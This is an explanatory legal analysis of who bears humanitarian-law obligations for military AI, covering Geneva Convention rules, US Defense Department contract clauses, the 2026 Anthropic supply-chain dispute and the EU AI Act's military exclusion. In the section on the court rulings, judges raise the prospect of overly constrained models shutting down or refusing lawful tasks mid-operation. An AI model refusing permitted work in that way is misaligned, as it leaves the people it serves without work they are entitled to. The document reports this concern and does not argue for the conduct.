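# States' view that only states bear humanitarian-law obligations for military AI

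## Who is bound by humanitarian law, and where companies stand

International humanitarian law, also called the law of war or the law of armed conflict, limits how people fight armed conflicts. Its core treaties are the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, which every state has ratified, and the Additional Protocols of 1977. None of them mentions artificial intelligence, but most of their rules apply whatever technology a force uses.

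Armed forces now buy much of their AI from private companies, including targeting software, language models and cloud computing. States have generally treated humanitarian-law duties as their own, and have dealt with these suppliers through contracts, criminal law and export licences. Whether humanitarian law supports this arrangement depends on whom it binds.

Three rules of humanitarian law matter most for an attack. Distinction requires attackers to tell civilians and civilian objects apart from military targets, and to aim only at military targets. Proportionality forbids an attack if the attackers expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage they anticipate. Whether an attack meets this rule depends on what the attackers expected, given the information reasonably available to them, not on how many people it killed. Precautions require attackers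 to do everything feasible to verify the target and minimize incidental civilian harm.

### The broad claim and the narrow one

Humanitarian law binds some armed groups as well as states, so the broad version of the states' position, that only states have obligations under it, is wrong as worded. Marten Zwanenburg (2024), in *The Role of the Private Sector in Ensuring Respect for IHL*, notes that Article 3 common to the four Geneva Conventions, and later Additional Protocol II, extended obligations to organised armed groups such as rebel forces.

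Individuals have obligations too, because both soldiers and civilians can go to prison for war crimes. Gauld's *Corporate Responsibility and Accountability in Armed Conflict* describes two prosecutions of businessmen after the Second World War, one of the head of a firm that supplied Zyklon B to the Nazi gas chambers and one of Krupp managers over forced labour. In 2023, two executives of the Swedish oil company Lundin went on trial for complicity in war crimes in Sudan. According to Zwanenburg, prosecutors allege that the company asked the Sudanese government to secure a potential oilfield, knowing that the army would have to seize the area by force. The latest Red Cross commentary on the Fourth Geneva Convention, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Key Common Provisions and Protection of Civilians in the 2025 Commentary*, reads it as obliging all states to search for people accused of grave breaches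 (the worst violations, which the treaties list) and to prosecute or extradite them, whatever their nationality.

War crimes consist of violations of humanitarian law, so classifying them under international criminal law, a separate field, does little to defend the broad claim. Even if that defense worked, armed groups would still be a counterexample.

The narrow claim is that a company, as a legal entity, has no direct obligations under humanitarian law, meaning obligations that international law itself imposes. On this view, a company can still have indirect obligations through a statute, licence or contract, and its staff can still be prosecuted.

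### Why companies might owe nothing directly

In Article 1 common to the four Geneva Conventions, the "High Contracting Parties", which are states, promise to obey the Conventions and to "ensure respect" for them. Sari and Evans (2026), in *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict*, conclude that private businesses therefore have no duties under the article, and cite a 2013 judgment of the Versailles court of appeal in a case against the French companies Alstom and Veolia. They also conclude that nothing in humanitarian law requires industry to make sure that the AI it sells complies. They describe the law's reach over industry as "more limited and mostly indirect in nature".

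The fact that companies never signed the Conventions does not by itself show that humanitarian law doesn't bind them, because rebel groups never signed either and are bound. Zwanenburg gives two reasons for treating companies differently. First, the treaties expressly address armed groups but contain almost nothing on business. Second, only an entity with legal personality under international law can hold obligations under it, and on the majority view companies in principle lack that personality. Zwanenburg acknowledges that some commentators disagree, and that others treat companies as "partial" subjects of international law.

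Article 53 of the First Geneva Convention appears to bind companies directly. It forbids "individuals, societies, firms or companies" to use the red cross emblem without entitlement, and Zwanenburg calls it the only direct reference to businesses in any humanitarian-law treaty. Zwanenburg argues that it could bind companies directly only if they already had legal personality, but this is a little circular, because a treaty rule addressed to firms would itself be some evidence that they have it. Even if Article 53 does bind companies directly, it covers only misuse of the emblem, so a supplier of targeting software could comply with it while its product helped to kill civilians.

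### The Red Cross position

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which states have mandated to protect people in armed conflict and to promote humanitarian law, has gone further. *Business and International Humanitarian Law*, its 2006 brochure for company managers, says that a business whose activities are "closely linked to an armed conflict must also respect applicable rules". Direct support to one side in a battle meets that test, and activities far from any battlefield may meet it too. The company need not intend to help either side. A company that breaks ordinary criminal law in circumstances unrelated to the conflict does not violate humanitarian law. The ICRC admitted that the line between these situations is hard to draw.

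That contradicts the narrow claim outright. In 2024, however, the ICRC and the Australian and French Red Cross societies replaced the brochure and introduced the new one in different terms. According to the ICRC's *What private businesses need to know about international humanitarian law* (2024), the law "directly binds all individuals whose activities are sufficiently connected to an armed conflict". Those individuals can include company staff, and through them the law "can directly apply to the operations of a private business". Both the company and its people can be liable, occasionally under international law but mostly under national law. The Australian Red Cross's *How is international humanitarian law relevant to your business* likewise describes the law as binding on "the personnel of private businesses".

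The 2024 text still allows for obligations that apply directly to a "person or entity", so it would be too much to call this a retreat. But its firmest sentence is about individuals, and a defender of the narrow claim can accept it in full. The ICRC has been cautious on military AI in particular. In its *Frequently asked questions* on the subject, it advises technology companies that they "should" take steps to avoid contributing to violations. Jonathan Horowitz, an ICRC legal adviser writing in a personal capacity for the website Just Security, holds the warring parties primarily responsible and adds that some of the precautions recommended to companies may already be duties under national law.

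The 2006 sentence is good evidence that the narrow claim has a serious opponent, but weaker evidence that the claim is wrong. The ICRC is the best-known interpreter of humanitarian law, though states make the law. Its brochure cites no treaty article or judgment to support the claim about enterprises, and includes a warning that it is not a comprehensive legal analysis.

The 2011 UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights call on companies to respect humanitarian-law standards in armed conflict, but they do not bind anyone, as both Gauld and Sari and Evans observe. The United Kingdom was the first country to adopt a national plan to carry them out, but the plan does not specifically mention humanitarian law.

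The Montreux Document of 2008, on private military and security companies, is not binding either, but it is more informative because the UK and almost 60 other states support it. As Sari and Evans summarise it, a state that hires such a company must ensure that the company respects humanitarian law. The company must follow the rules of humanitarian law that domestic law imposes on it, while its personnel must comply with humanitarian law without that qualification. This is very close to the narrow claim and incompatible with the broad one. It is less clear whether the document covers AI suppliers. Sari and Evans think that a firm which maintains or operates weapons systems may qualify, and that, on a wide reading, the provider of a language model behind the Maven Smart System, which the United States has used in its operations in Iran, might too.

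### What states owe for the conduct of companies

If companies have no direct duties, states' duties concerning them matter more. These depend partly on attribution, the rules that decide when a private person's or company's conduct counts as the state's own. Soldiers' conduct counts because they are part of the state. A company's conduct counts if the company acts on the state's instructions or under the state's direction or control. In an example from Sari and Evans, a firm runs an AI platform for the Ministry of Defence under a commercial contract, and the ministry must make sure that the firm's work is lawful to the extent that the firm works under the ministry's direction. Attribution makes the state responsible for the company's conduct but gives the company no obligation of its own.

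The duty to ensure respect in common Article 1 may reach further, and lawyers read it in three ways:

- **Own organs and agents.** A state must ensure respect by its armed forces and other authorities, and by anyone acting on its instructions or under its direction or control.
- **Everyone within the jurisdiction.** A state must also see to it that private people and companies on its territory respect the law, even those it does not control. Dörmann and Serralvo, in the *International Review of the Red Cross*, extend the duty to "the population as a whole".
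- **Other states too.** Every party to the Conventions must try to prevent or stop violations by every other party. The ICRC holds this view, and Sari and Evans report that the International Court of Justice has endorsed it.

The UK takes a middle position, which it has defended in court. Al-Haq, a Palestinian human rights organisation, challenged the government's decision to keep supplying F-35 fighter parts to a shared pool from which Israel could draw. It argued that the UK had to ensure respect by Israel, over which it had influence if not jurisdiction. The High Court's judgment in *Al-Haq v Secretary of State for Business and Trade* (2025) records the government's reply that the duty covers "all those within a party's jurisdiction", and that the drafters would have written it down if they had meant to impose the heavy burden of policing other states. The United States, Canada and Israel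 share this view. The government conceded that it may be a minority view, but argued that the International Court of Justice had never heard serious argument on the point and that states do not in practice act to make other states comply.

The High Court did not decide who was right, and later that year the Court of Appeal, in *The King on the application of Al-Haq* (2025), refused permission to appeal. Scholars have also criticized the wide reading. A critique from the Lieber Institute at West Point points out that the 1960 commentary, which the ICRC cites to show that its view is long-standing, was the private work of its editors and described only what states "should" do.

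This disagreement matters less to suppliers than it may seem, because on all three readings the duty belongs to the state. Sari and Evans infer from the UK's reading that the government has accepted a duty to ensure that AI developers within its jurisdiction respect humanitarian law. That duty can apply even if humanitarian law does not bind companies themselves, because the rules on war crimes already bind the people who work for them. Accepting it therefore does not concede the ICRC's point about business, although one might object that nobody can "respect" a law that does not bind them.

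The main British statute is the *Geneva Conventions Act 1957*. Under section 1, a person of any nationality who commits, aids, abets or procures a grave breach, inside or outside the UK, is guilty of an offence. The ICRC's *Model Geneva Conventions Act for common law States* (2025) offers other countries the same formula.

### A worked case: software that undercounts civilians

Suppose a British company sells the Ministry of Defence a program that recommends targets and forecasts civilian harm. In a war between states, the program recommends a strike on an enemy command post and forecasts two civilian deaths. Its data on civilian movements are faulty. The commander relies on the forecast, and the strike kills forty civilians, far more than destroying the command post could justify. One of the company's engineers already knew of the fault. Sari and Evans analyse a similar case, without the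 engineer, taken from training cards that a British defence laboratory helped develop.

Under humanitarian law, the commander is responsible for the decision, which is judged by what was reasonable to expect beforehand. If the commander understood and reviewed the program's reasoning and reasonably weighed the other information reasonably available, the forty deaths may have resulted from an honest and reasonable mistake, which is not a violation. If the commander simply accepted the number, Sari and Evans have no doubt that the commander breached the duty of precaution.

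A breach of that duty is not automatically a crime. The relevant grave breach is launching an attack *knowing* that it will cause excessive civilian harm, and this commander expected two deaths. Sari and Evans warn, however, that blind reliance on a program can make an attack indiscriminate, and that courts have inferred from some indiscriminate attacks that the attacker was deliberately targeting civilians, which is a war crime.

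Under the international law of state responsibility, the state answers for the commander's breach because the commander's conduct counts as its own. This requires no finding about the company, and the state cannot escape responsibility by blaming the supplier. If the commander acted reasonably, attention would probably shift to the officials who tested and approved the program, since commanders may rely on their work.

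The engineer could face prosecution under the 1957 Act for aiding a grave breach. Sari and Evans consider such charges possible for suppliers' staff in this kind of case. But the charge requires that someone committed a grave breach, and if the forecast truly deceived the commander, nobody launched the attack knowing that it would be excessive. The charge against the engineer who let this happen therefore becomes weaker the more completely the program misled the commander. A prosecutor might argue instead that the engineer committed the breach, with the commander as an unwitting instrument, but knowing that a program has a fault is not the same as knowing that a particular strike will kill forty people. The engineer is in much greater legal danger if the commander also knew the real figure and attacked anyway with the engineer's knowing help.

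If the narrow claim is right, the company bears no responsibility under humanitarian law itself. The ICRC's 2006 position is less demanding here than it looks. Forecasting the effects of strikes is surely linked closely enough to the conflict, but the brochure required businesses to respect *applicable* rules, and the rules on proportionality and precautions apply to those who plan or decide upon an attack. A supplier that delivered a program months earlier did neither. The two views would differ more if the company's own staff ran the program during the operation and helped to plan the strike, though they might well then be acting under the ministry's direction, in which case the UK would be responsible for their conduct.

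The remaining option is national law, under which victims might bring a civil claim. A criminal charge against the company is harder to predict because, although the 1957 Act applies to "any person", the High Court described its offence as one of "individual criminal liability". Humanitarian law did not require the company to design the program differently, so the ministry's own remedy would depend largely on the terms of its contract.

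## US Defense Department rules and contracts

The US Defense Department, also called the Department of War since September 2025, has standard contract clauses on humanitarian law, which it calls the law of war. The clauses carry out Directive 2311.01, the Department's internal order on preventing and reporting violations. VanLandingham (2022), in *Directive 2311.01 on the Law of War Program (U.S. Dept. Defense)*, traces the directive to the Department's 1974 response to atrocities by US troops in Vietnam, such as the My Lai massacre. The current version dates from July 2020, and the Department of Defense's *Other Official Documents Related to the Law of War* lists no later one.

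### Directive 2311.01

Paragraph 1.2.b comes closest to stating who bears these obligations. It refers to the "law of war obligations of the United States" and makes it policy that contractors assigned to or accompanying deployed forces observe and enforce them. On a natural reading, the obligations belong to the state and the contractors help carry them out.

Other paragraphs put this into practice. Contracts must require accompanying contractors to run prevention programmes and train their people (2.6.d), and to report incidents (4.1.b). Officials refer alleged war crimes by contractors for possible prosecution (2.7.e). Such prosecutions are hard to reconcile with the broad claim that humanitarian law binds only states.

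The directive gives the narrow claim only weak support, because a government department writing to its own staff has good reason to mention the government's obligations and little reason to list anyone else's.

### The standard contract clause

The main clause is *Contractor Personnel Supporting U.S. Armed Forces Deployed Outside the United States* (2023), part of the Department's supplement to the federal procurement rules. It requires the contractor to comply with the applicable provisions of the law of war, ensure that its personnel know and follow them, and run an effective programme to prevent violations by employees and subcontractors. Everyone with formal permission to accompany the forces needs basic law-of-war training, and a contract may require advanced training for some. The Department added the training and reporting requirements to an earlier version of the clause through a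 rule in the Federal Register (2009).

The clause requires the contractor to report to military investigators any alleged offence under the US military justice code or the Military Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Act, which lets federal courts try certain crimes committed abroad. So a breach of humanitarian law that is not a crime under either statute seems to fall outside this reporting requirement, although the directive refers more broadly to incidents. If an employee violates the contract's requirements, the Department can make the contractor replace that person at its own expense, and may still terminate the contract.

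The words "shall comply" don't show whether the law of war would bind a company without the contract. The same sentence requires the company to obey American and host-country law, which binds it with or without a contract, and to follow a military commander's instructions, which may bind it only because it signed. The word "applicable" doesn't settle which of these two kinds of obligation the law of war is.

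The clause's definition of the law of war covers international law on the conduct of hostilities that is "binding on the United States or its individual citizens". Because it includes individuals, the Department's own wording contradicts the broad claim that only states have obligations. The definition's omission of companies is the closest the clause comes to the narrow claim, though it does not deny that companies have obligations.

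If contractor staff carry weapons for self-defence, the clause places all liability for using them "solely with the Contractor and the Contractor employee". That may settle who pays, but a contract cannot change the international rules on when a state is responsible for a contractor's conduct.

### Companies that only deliver software

Whether the clause covers a software supplier depends on where its people work. The *Contract clauses* section of the Code of Federal Regulations requires officials to use the clause in contracts "for performance in a designated operational area" that authorize contractor personnel to support US forces deployed abroad. A designated operational area is one that a commander has marked out for a military operation. The rule expressly includes purchases of commercial products and services, so selling an off-the-shelf model does not exempt a company.

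If a company supplies a targeting program and stations two engineers at a base in the operational area to keep it running, the clause requires the company to have a prevention programme that covers them. The clause does not apply if the engineers do the same work remotely from Virginia, because both of its categories of personnel exclude people who support operations from within the United States. It also does not apply if the company delivers the program and sends nobody.

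The directive has a similar limit, since it covers contractors assigned to or accompanying the forces. Physical presence is a sensible test for guards and interpreters but a poor one for software work, because an engineer in Virginia may affect more strikes than a colleague at the base.

A software contract that lacks the standard clause may still include a law-of-war term that an official negotiated. To check that delivered weapons would be lawful to use, the Department relies mainly on review by its own lawyers. This practice fits the states' position, but a state can review weapons itself and still believe that the seller has duties.

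### The Law of War Manual

The *DOD Law of War Manual* (2015, last updated July 2023) sets out the Defense Department's interpretation of the law. It does not necessarily represent the view of the US government as a whole.

Section 4.15 covers people who are not members of the armed forces but are authorized to accompany them. It deals mainly with how the enemy may treat them, including whether they may be attacked and their entitlement to prisoner-of-war status if captured. The section is about individuals, so it does not cover a company that operates only in its home country.

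Section 6.5.9 of the Defense Department's Law of War Manual, on autonomous weapons, places the duties of distinction and proportionality on persons, so an AI system cannot bear them. The law does not require a weapon to make legal judgments, even if its software can select a target; the people who use it must comply. Because the section places these duties on persons, it counts against the broad claim that only states bear humanitarian-law obligations. But it distinguishes people from machines, not armed forces from companies, so it doesn't settle whether a company that develops such a weapon has any duties.

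Section 18.13 follows the directive on reporting. In it, the Department of Defense quotes a requirement that contractor personnel and subcontractors "assigned to or accompanying" its forces report incidents through their chain of command, and that contracts require them to do so. The 2023 edition still cites the 2006 version of the directive here, though the 2020 version had replaced it. According to The Debrief, the important additions in 2023 concerned when forces may treat people and objects as lawful targets, which is a matter for those who plan and carry out attacks.

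None of these passages from the directive, the clause and the manual denies that companies have obligations under humanitarian law. Anyone who cites them as evidence that only states have such obligations is inferring this from whom the passages address.

### The "any lawful use" dispute

In 2026 the Department had to publicly defend its view of a supplier's role. On January 9, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Department contract for AI services. The Department was already negotiating over similar wording with Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models.

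The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes Anthropic's dealings with the Defense Department. Since July 2025 Anthropic had held an agreement worth up to $200 million, and the Department used a special version of Claude through other companies' platforms. Anthropic's terms allowed the Department to use Claude for analysing foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations. In fall 2025 the Department asked Anthropic to remove all remaining restrictions. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

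Anthropic argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible. At a meeting on February 24, Hegseth called the concerns "understandable" but said other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Department. He gave Anthropic until February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, the Department would either label it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused on February 26, though he accepted in his statement that the Department, "not private companies, makes military decisions".

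The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. In March the Department formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate statutes, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief.

The Department's reasons came mostly from a four-page memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael. In it, he warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation, and objected to terms that would constrain the Department "beyond what is in the law". He also accused Anthropic of demanding an "approval role" in operational decisions. Michael later explained that this referred to a December 2025 meeting at which Anthropic said the Department would have to call it in real time for an exception to one of the two restrictions.

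That would have been a real but narrow say over operations, and it is the best evidence for the complaint about a veto. Anthropic had the better evidence on the technical point, showing without contradiction that it could not access, change or shut down a model once the Department had deployed it. Its part in deployment ended when it provided the model, so the standard law-of-war clause would not have covered it unless it sent staff to an operational area.

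Supporters of the government's position focused on who controls the models. In April the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, said in a statement carried by the radio station WFMD that the military "needs full access" to models built into its sensitive systems. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepted that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but objected to the uncertainty that arises when the vendor of an essential system keeps control over lawful military uses.

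### Two rulings under two statutes

On August 27 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal district court in San Francisco, ruled for Anthropic on almost all its claims. The statute at issue, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce unwanted functions or otherwise subvert it. Lin held that Anthropic did not meet this definition. She also found that the government had punished the company for protected speech without first giving it a proper chance to respond.

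The Northern District of California ruling rests partly on the government's own conduct. Days before calling Anthropic a threat, Hegseth had proposed compelling it to supply the military. On March 4, the day Anthropic received the designation letter, Michael wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here" on a contract. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model.

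On September 25, the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), which concerned the other designation, made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the opinion at length, the majority read this law as covering the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function, even without a bad motive. The judges accepted that Anthropic acted with "noble intentions", but found it enough that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version. The fact that deployed models stay fixed did not change their view, because the Department could not be expected to use AI "trapped in amber". Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge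 Gregory Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing operations to fail.

The majority also rejected the free-speech claim. In its view, the Department excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions on AI regulation. The majority considered any error over advance notice harmless because Anthropic had later argued its case and lost.

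Judge Karen Henderson dissented, concluding that the statute covers only subversive and deceptive acts because it lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage". On her reading, it does not cover a contractor that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes. On the majority's reading, any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Frazier (2026) likewise criticizes the majority in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words indicated a different kind of threat.

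The two rulings are compatible on the statutes. The appeals court had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition, and Congress gave only that court the power to review designations under the 2018 law. The rulings are much harder to reconcile on speech, where the two courts drew opposite conclusions about the government's motive from largely the same events. This may be partly because Lin was also reviewing the president's order and Hegseth's ban on dealings with Anthropic, both of which openly attacked the company's attitude. In practice, the Department can keep Claude out of its supply chain, but Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban and the order to contractors.

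Neither ruling is likely to be final. The government's appeal against Lin's preliminary order of March was on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The petition was still undecided on November 20, when Morse published *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026). Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

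### Who decides on lawful use

Neither court decided a question of humanitarian law. The claims were about free speech, due process, and the statutes on procurement and administrative decisions. One of Anthropic's two restrictions, on surveillance of Americans, had little to do with humanitarian law. The other, on autonomous warfare, could have raised a humanitarian-law question, since an unreliable model may fail to tell civilians from soldiers. But Anthropic defended that restriction by citing Claude's limits and the company's own values, not a legal duty to impose it.

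The dispute is good evidence that the Department thinks it, rather than its suppliers, should decide how the military uses AI. An "any lawful use" term removes the supplier's limits and leaves the Department, in practice, to judge what is lawful. Anthropic largely accepted that the Department makes military decisions, and even Lin, who ruled against the government, considered the Department free to choose another vendor.

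The contract term is weak evidence about who has obligations, because a government that believed companies had direct obligations could have insisted on it too. A commander decides whether to launch an attack, but the pilot who carries it out also has duties under humanitarian law. State conduct helps form customary international law only if the state acts from a belief about what international law requires or permits. The Department instead cited security and control over operations, and its legal authority came from American procurement statutes.

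The word "lawful" presumably excludes uses that violate the law of war from what the contract allows, so the supplier could object to them. But it would first have to learn of them, and according to the Northern District of California order, Anthropic could not see the Department's prompts. Asking questions was also risky. An Anthropic executive raised the use of Claude in a military operation with one of the Department's software vendors. According to Bot Mutiny, media reports in the court record linked the company's concerns to the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the Department that Anthropic had no objection to that use, but Michael's memorandum still listed the questioning among the reasons for treating the company as a risk.

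## The EU AI Act's military exclusion and the laws that still reach suppliers

The American rules bind a supplier mainly through its contract. A legislature can go further and impose duties on every company that sells a type of product, as the European Union did for civilian AI in the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. The Act puts duties on "providers", who develop AI systems and sell them or put them into service, and on "deployers", who use them professionally. It bans a few practices and sets requirements for high-risk systems. Article 2(3) exempts military AI from the Act.

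### What Article 2(3) excludes

The paragraph has three parts, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope* reproduces in full. Under the first, the Act does not apply to areas outside EU law or affect member states' powers over national security, whoever carries out the task for them. The second excludes AI systems "where and in so far" as people sell them, put them into service or use them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The third excludes systems that are not sold or put into service in the EU, if their output is used there exclusively for those purposes. The Act otherwise covers foreign companies whose systems produce output for use in the EU, so this part makes clear that it does not cover, say, an American firm that analyses drone footage on its own servers for a European army.

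The word "exclusively" means that a single civilian purpose can bring a system under the Act, but the phrase "where and in so far" keeps the system's military use exempt.

The second part applies "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities". The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) conclude that the exclusion depends on a system's purpose or use, not on who is using it, and can therefore cover private operators. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the wording on this point is hard to read another way. Article 2(3) thus separates military purposes from civilian ones and treats an army and its supplier alike, which makes it a poor text to cite for the view that only states have obligations.

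### The reasons in Recital 24

Recital 24, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, is more useful to defenders of that view. It justifies the military exclusion partly by Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, under which national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state. It also says that defence policy is subject to public international law, "the more appropriate legal framework" for AI in the context of lethal force.

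The second reason shows that the EU preferred public international law, but not whom it thought that law binds. Public international law includes the rules on war crimes, which bind individuals. A legislator who believed that humanitarian law also binds companies directly could have written the same recital, and might have found it easier to justify, because suppliers would still have had duties.

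### How the clause changed

In 2021 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed to exclude from the AI Act systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes". Under Slovenia's presidency, the Council, which represents the member states' governments, added an exclusion for national security and the argument about public international law. *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)*, a paper from the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), criticized both versions for leaving unclear whether the Act would cover a system that a company developed on its own initiative to sell to armies.

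The Council's 2022 negotiating position exempted both the sale and the use of AI for military, defence or national security purposes. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations* reported that a number of member states had wanted this. Henning's *The Member States’ Wish List* reports that in the final talks of December 2023, the European Parliament wanted more prohibitions while the governments wanted more exemptions. The text the Council presented there already contained the phrase about the type of entity and the rule on output, but both covered only military and defence purposes. The final Act extended them to national security and added "exclusively" to the rule on output. Agence Europe called the security part of the deal a victory for the Council and noted that it covered military use by an external contractor.

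The final wording also resolves ECNL's question in the supplier's favour, because it exempts a company that sells a system only to armies, even if no army ordered the system.

ECNL and allied groups such as European Digital Rights and Access Now had asked for a much narrower exclusion, limited to operations under the EU's common foreign and security policy. They also wanted the recital to mention humanitarian law by name, but their draft required compliance from the "Member States and/or the EU" and did not mention companies. They may simply have been following the recital's structure, but even these opponents of the exclusion wrote about international law as something for states to obey.

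### One system, three versions

Suppose a company in the EU sells a program that identifies people from a distance by matching faces in video against a database. The Act lists this use as high-risk. The duties for such systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original date, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. In the preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the legislators blamed late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

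If a company sells its system only to an army, neither has any duties under the Act, now or after December 2027. Even the Act's prohibitions don't apply, so the company could build its database by collecting faces indiscriminately from the internet, which the Act forbids for civilian systems. Data-protection law might still stop it, because Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024) argues that this law still applies when private companies are involved in the processing.

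A company that sells the same product to an army and a police force must make it comply with the AI Act. The Commission's guidelines reach this conclusion in a nearly identical example. The company will need to manage risks, control the quality of its data, allow for human oversight and pass a conformity assessment. The police will have duties as a deployer, but the army will not. These duties start on 2 December 2027. If the company put the product on the market before then, it and the police have until August 2030, the date in FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), unless the company significantly changes the design first.

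Since February 2025, the Act has banned police from using live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions such as searching for certain victims or preventing a terrorist attack. The ban covers only use, so it binds the police and not the seller. A year after the Act's prohibitions took effect, no authority had announced action to enforce any of them, according to FPF's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

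**Built for an army, later used by civilians.** If an airport operator takes over the army's system to look for people it has banned from the site, the Act applies, even if the civilian use is temporary. Under Recital 24, the airport operator is responsible for compliance, not the company that built the system for the army. An operator that starts using the system in 2028 must first check that it meets the high-risk requirements, which do not yet apply in early 2027. If the company itself sells the system to the airport, the company has a provider's duties, as in the second version.

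The third version worries critics most. Aljosa Ajanovic of European Digital Rights told Besliu (2026), in *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*, that a check at this point comes too late because regulators can no longer fully examine how the developer collected data and trained the model. Constantino and van der Linden (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation*, also doubt that anyone can guarantee compliance. The airport would have to document design choices that it did not make and that the army may have classified.

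### General-purpose models

Article 2(3) mentions only AI "systems". Under the Act, a language model is not a system until someone builds it into a product. Since August 2025, the Act has imposed separate duties on providers of general-purpose models, including technical documentation and a summary of training data.

Taken literally, the exclusion does not cover those models. The drafters evidently knew how to exclude models, because paragraphs 6 and 8 of the same article, which exclude scientific research and testing before sale, refer to "AI systems or AI models". But Recital 24's reasons apply to a model made for an army as much as to a finished targeting program, and the first part of Article 2(3) protects national security powers without mentioning systems. The literal reading seems stronger, but no court has settled the question.

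Whether the Act's duties for general-purpose AI models cover military models makes little difference to most companies. A company that sells one model to both the public and an army already has these duties because of its public sales. The army's use stays outside the Act, since the recital excludes military use of a civilian product, modified or not. The question matters for a model trained only for armed forces, but even then the duties would concern documentation, copyright and, for the most capable models, large-scale risks. None of them requires a model to help its users obey humanitarian law.

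### The gap at the design stage

The exclusion matters more because the law that Recital 24 describes as more appropriate than the Act mostly does not reach suppliers. Humanitarian law mainly binds the state that uses the product, not the company that the Act would have bound, so while the company is designing the product, there may be no one with a legal duty to make lawful use possible.

Sari and Evans make the fullest case that such a gap exists. They write about the United Kingdom, which has left the EU, but their argument rests largely on international law that also applies to EU members. War crimes legislation punishes how people use a system in war, not how it was designed. Under the OECD's non-binding guidelines, multinational companies should respect humanitarian law in situations of armed conflict, which leaves out design work in peacetime.

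The obvious candidate to fill the gap is legal review. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether its use would be unlawful. Sari and Evans find several limits to this duty:

- It falls on the state, so it doesn't apply while a company develops a product independently. It may apply earlier if the state funds the work.
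- It covers only weapons, means and methods of warfare. A program that merely advises a commander may be none of these, so the software that undercounted civilians in the earlier example might never get a mandatory review.
- It concerns use. Article 36 does not forbid a state to develop or own a weapon that it could not lawfully use, so the state has no such duty to pass on to industry.

The first limit matters more as companies start developing military products before a state orders them. Helsing, a European defence company founded in 2021, used venture capital to develop a strike drone and a decision-support platform, and British forces are now testing some of its products. If the UK decides to buy the drone, it must conduct a legal review, but by then the design will be largely finished. Sari and Evans fear that a ministry that finds a legal problem this late will have to choose between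 an expensive redesign and a generous reading of the law.

Even a well-timed review may not be enough for AI. Opinio Juris' *Legal Reviews of Military AI* (2026) points out that a state ordinarily reviews a system at a defined point, while developers keep changing the software. Whether a system is lawful also depends heavily on how a force uses it, so a reviewer has to specify the conditions for lawful use, not just approve or reject the product.

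Even without the military exclusion, the AI Act might not have closed the gap. Its high-risk list covers fields such as employment, education, migration and biometrics, but not weapons. Deleting Article 2(3) would have brought in the face-recognition program, but probably not software that selects buildings to bomb. Where the high-risk rules did apply, they would have required sound data and accurate results, which might well have exposed faulty data on civilian movements, but they would not have required the developer to consider proportionality. Critics are right that the exclusion removed duties from suppliers, but those duties were only partly the ones needed to comply with humanitarian law.

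### What defenders answer

Defenders of the exclusion can argue that the EU may legislate only where the member states have given it power, and that they have kept national security for themselves. Critics have a fair reply in *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), where the Court of Justice held that a state cannot escape EU law merely by invoking national security. According to Verfassungsblog, the judgment protects only purely governmental activity, which would make an exemption for private companies too broad. Constantino and van der Linden conclude that the treaty did not require the exemption. But the judgment concerned telecommunications data, not weapons, and a court might give governments more freedom over their armed forces.

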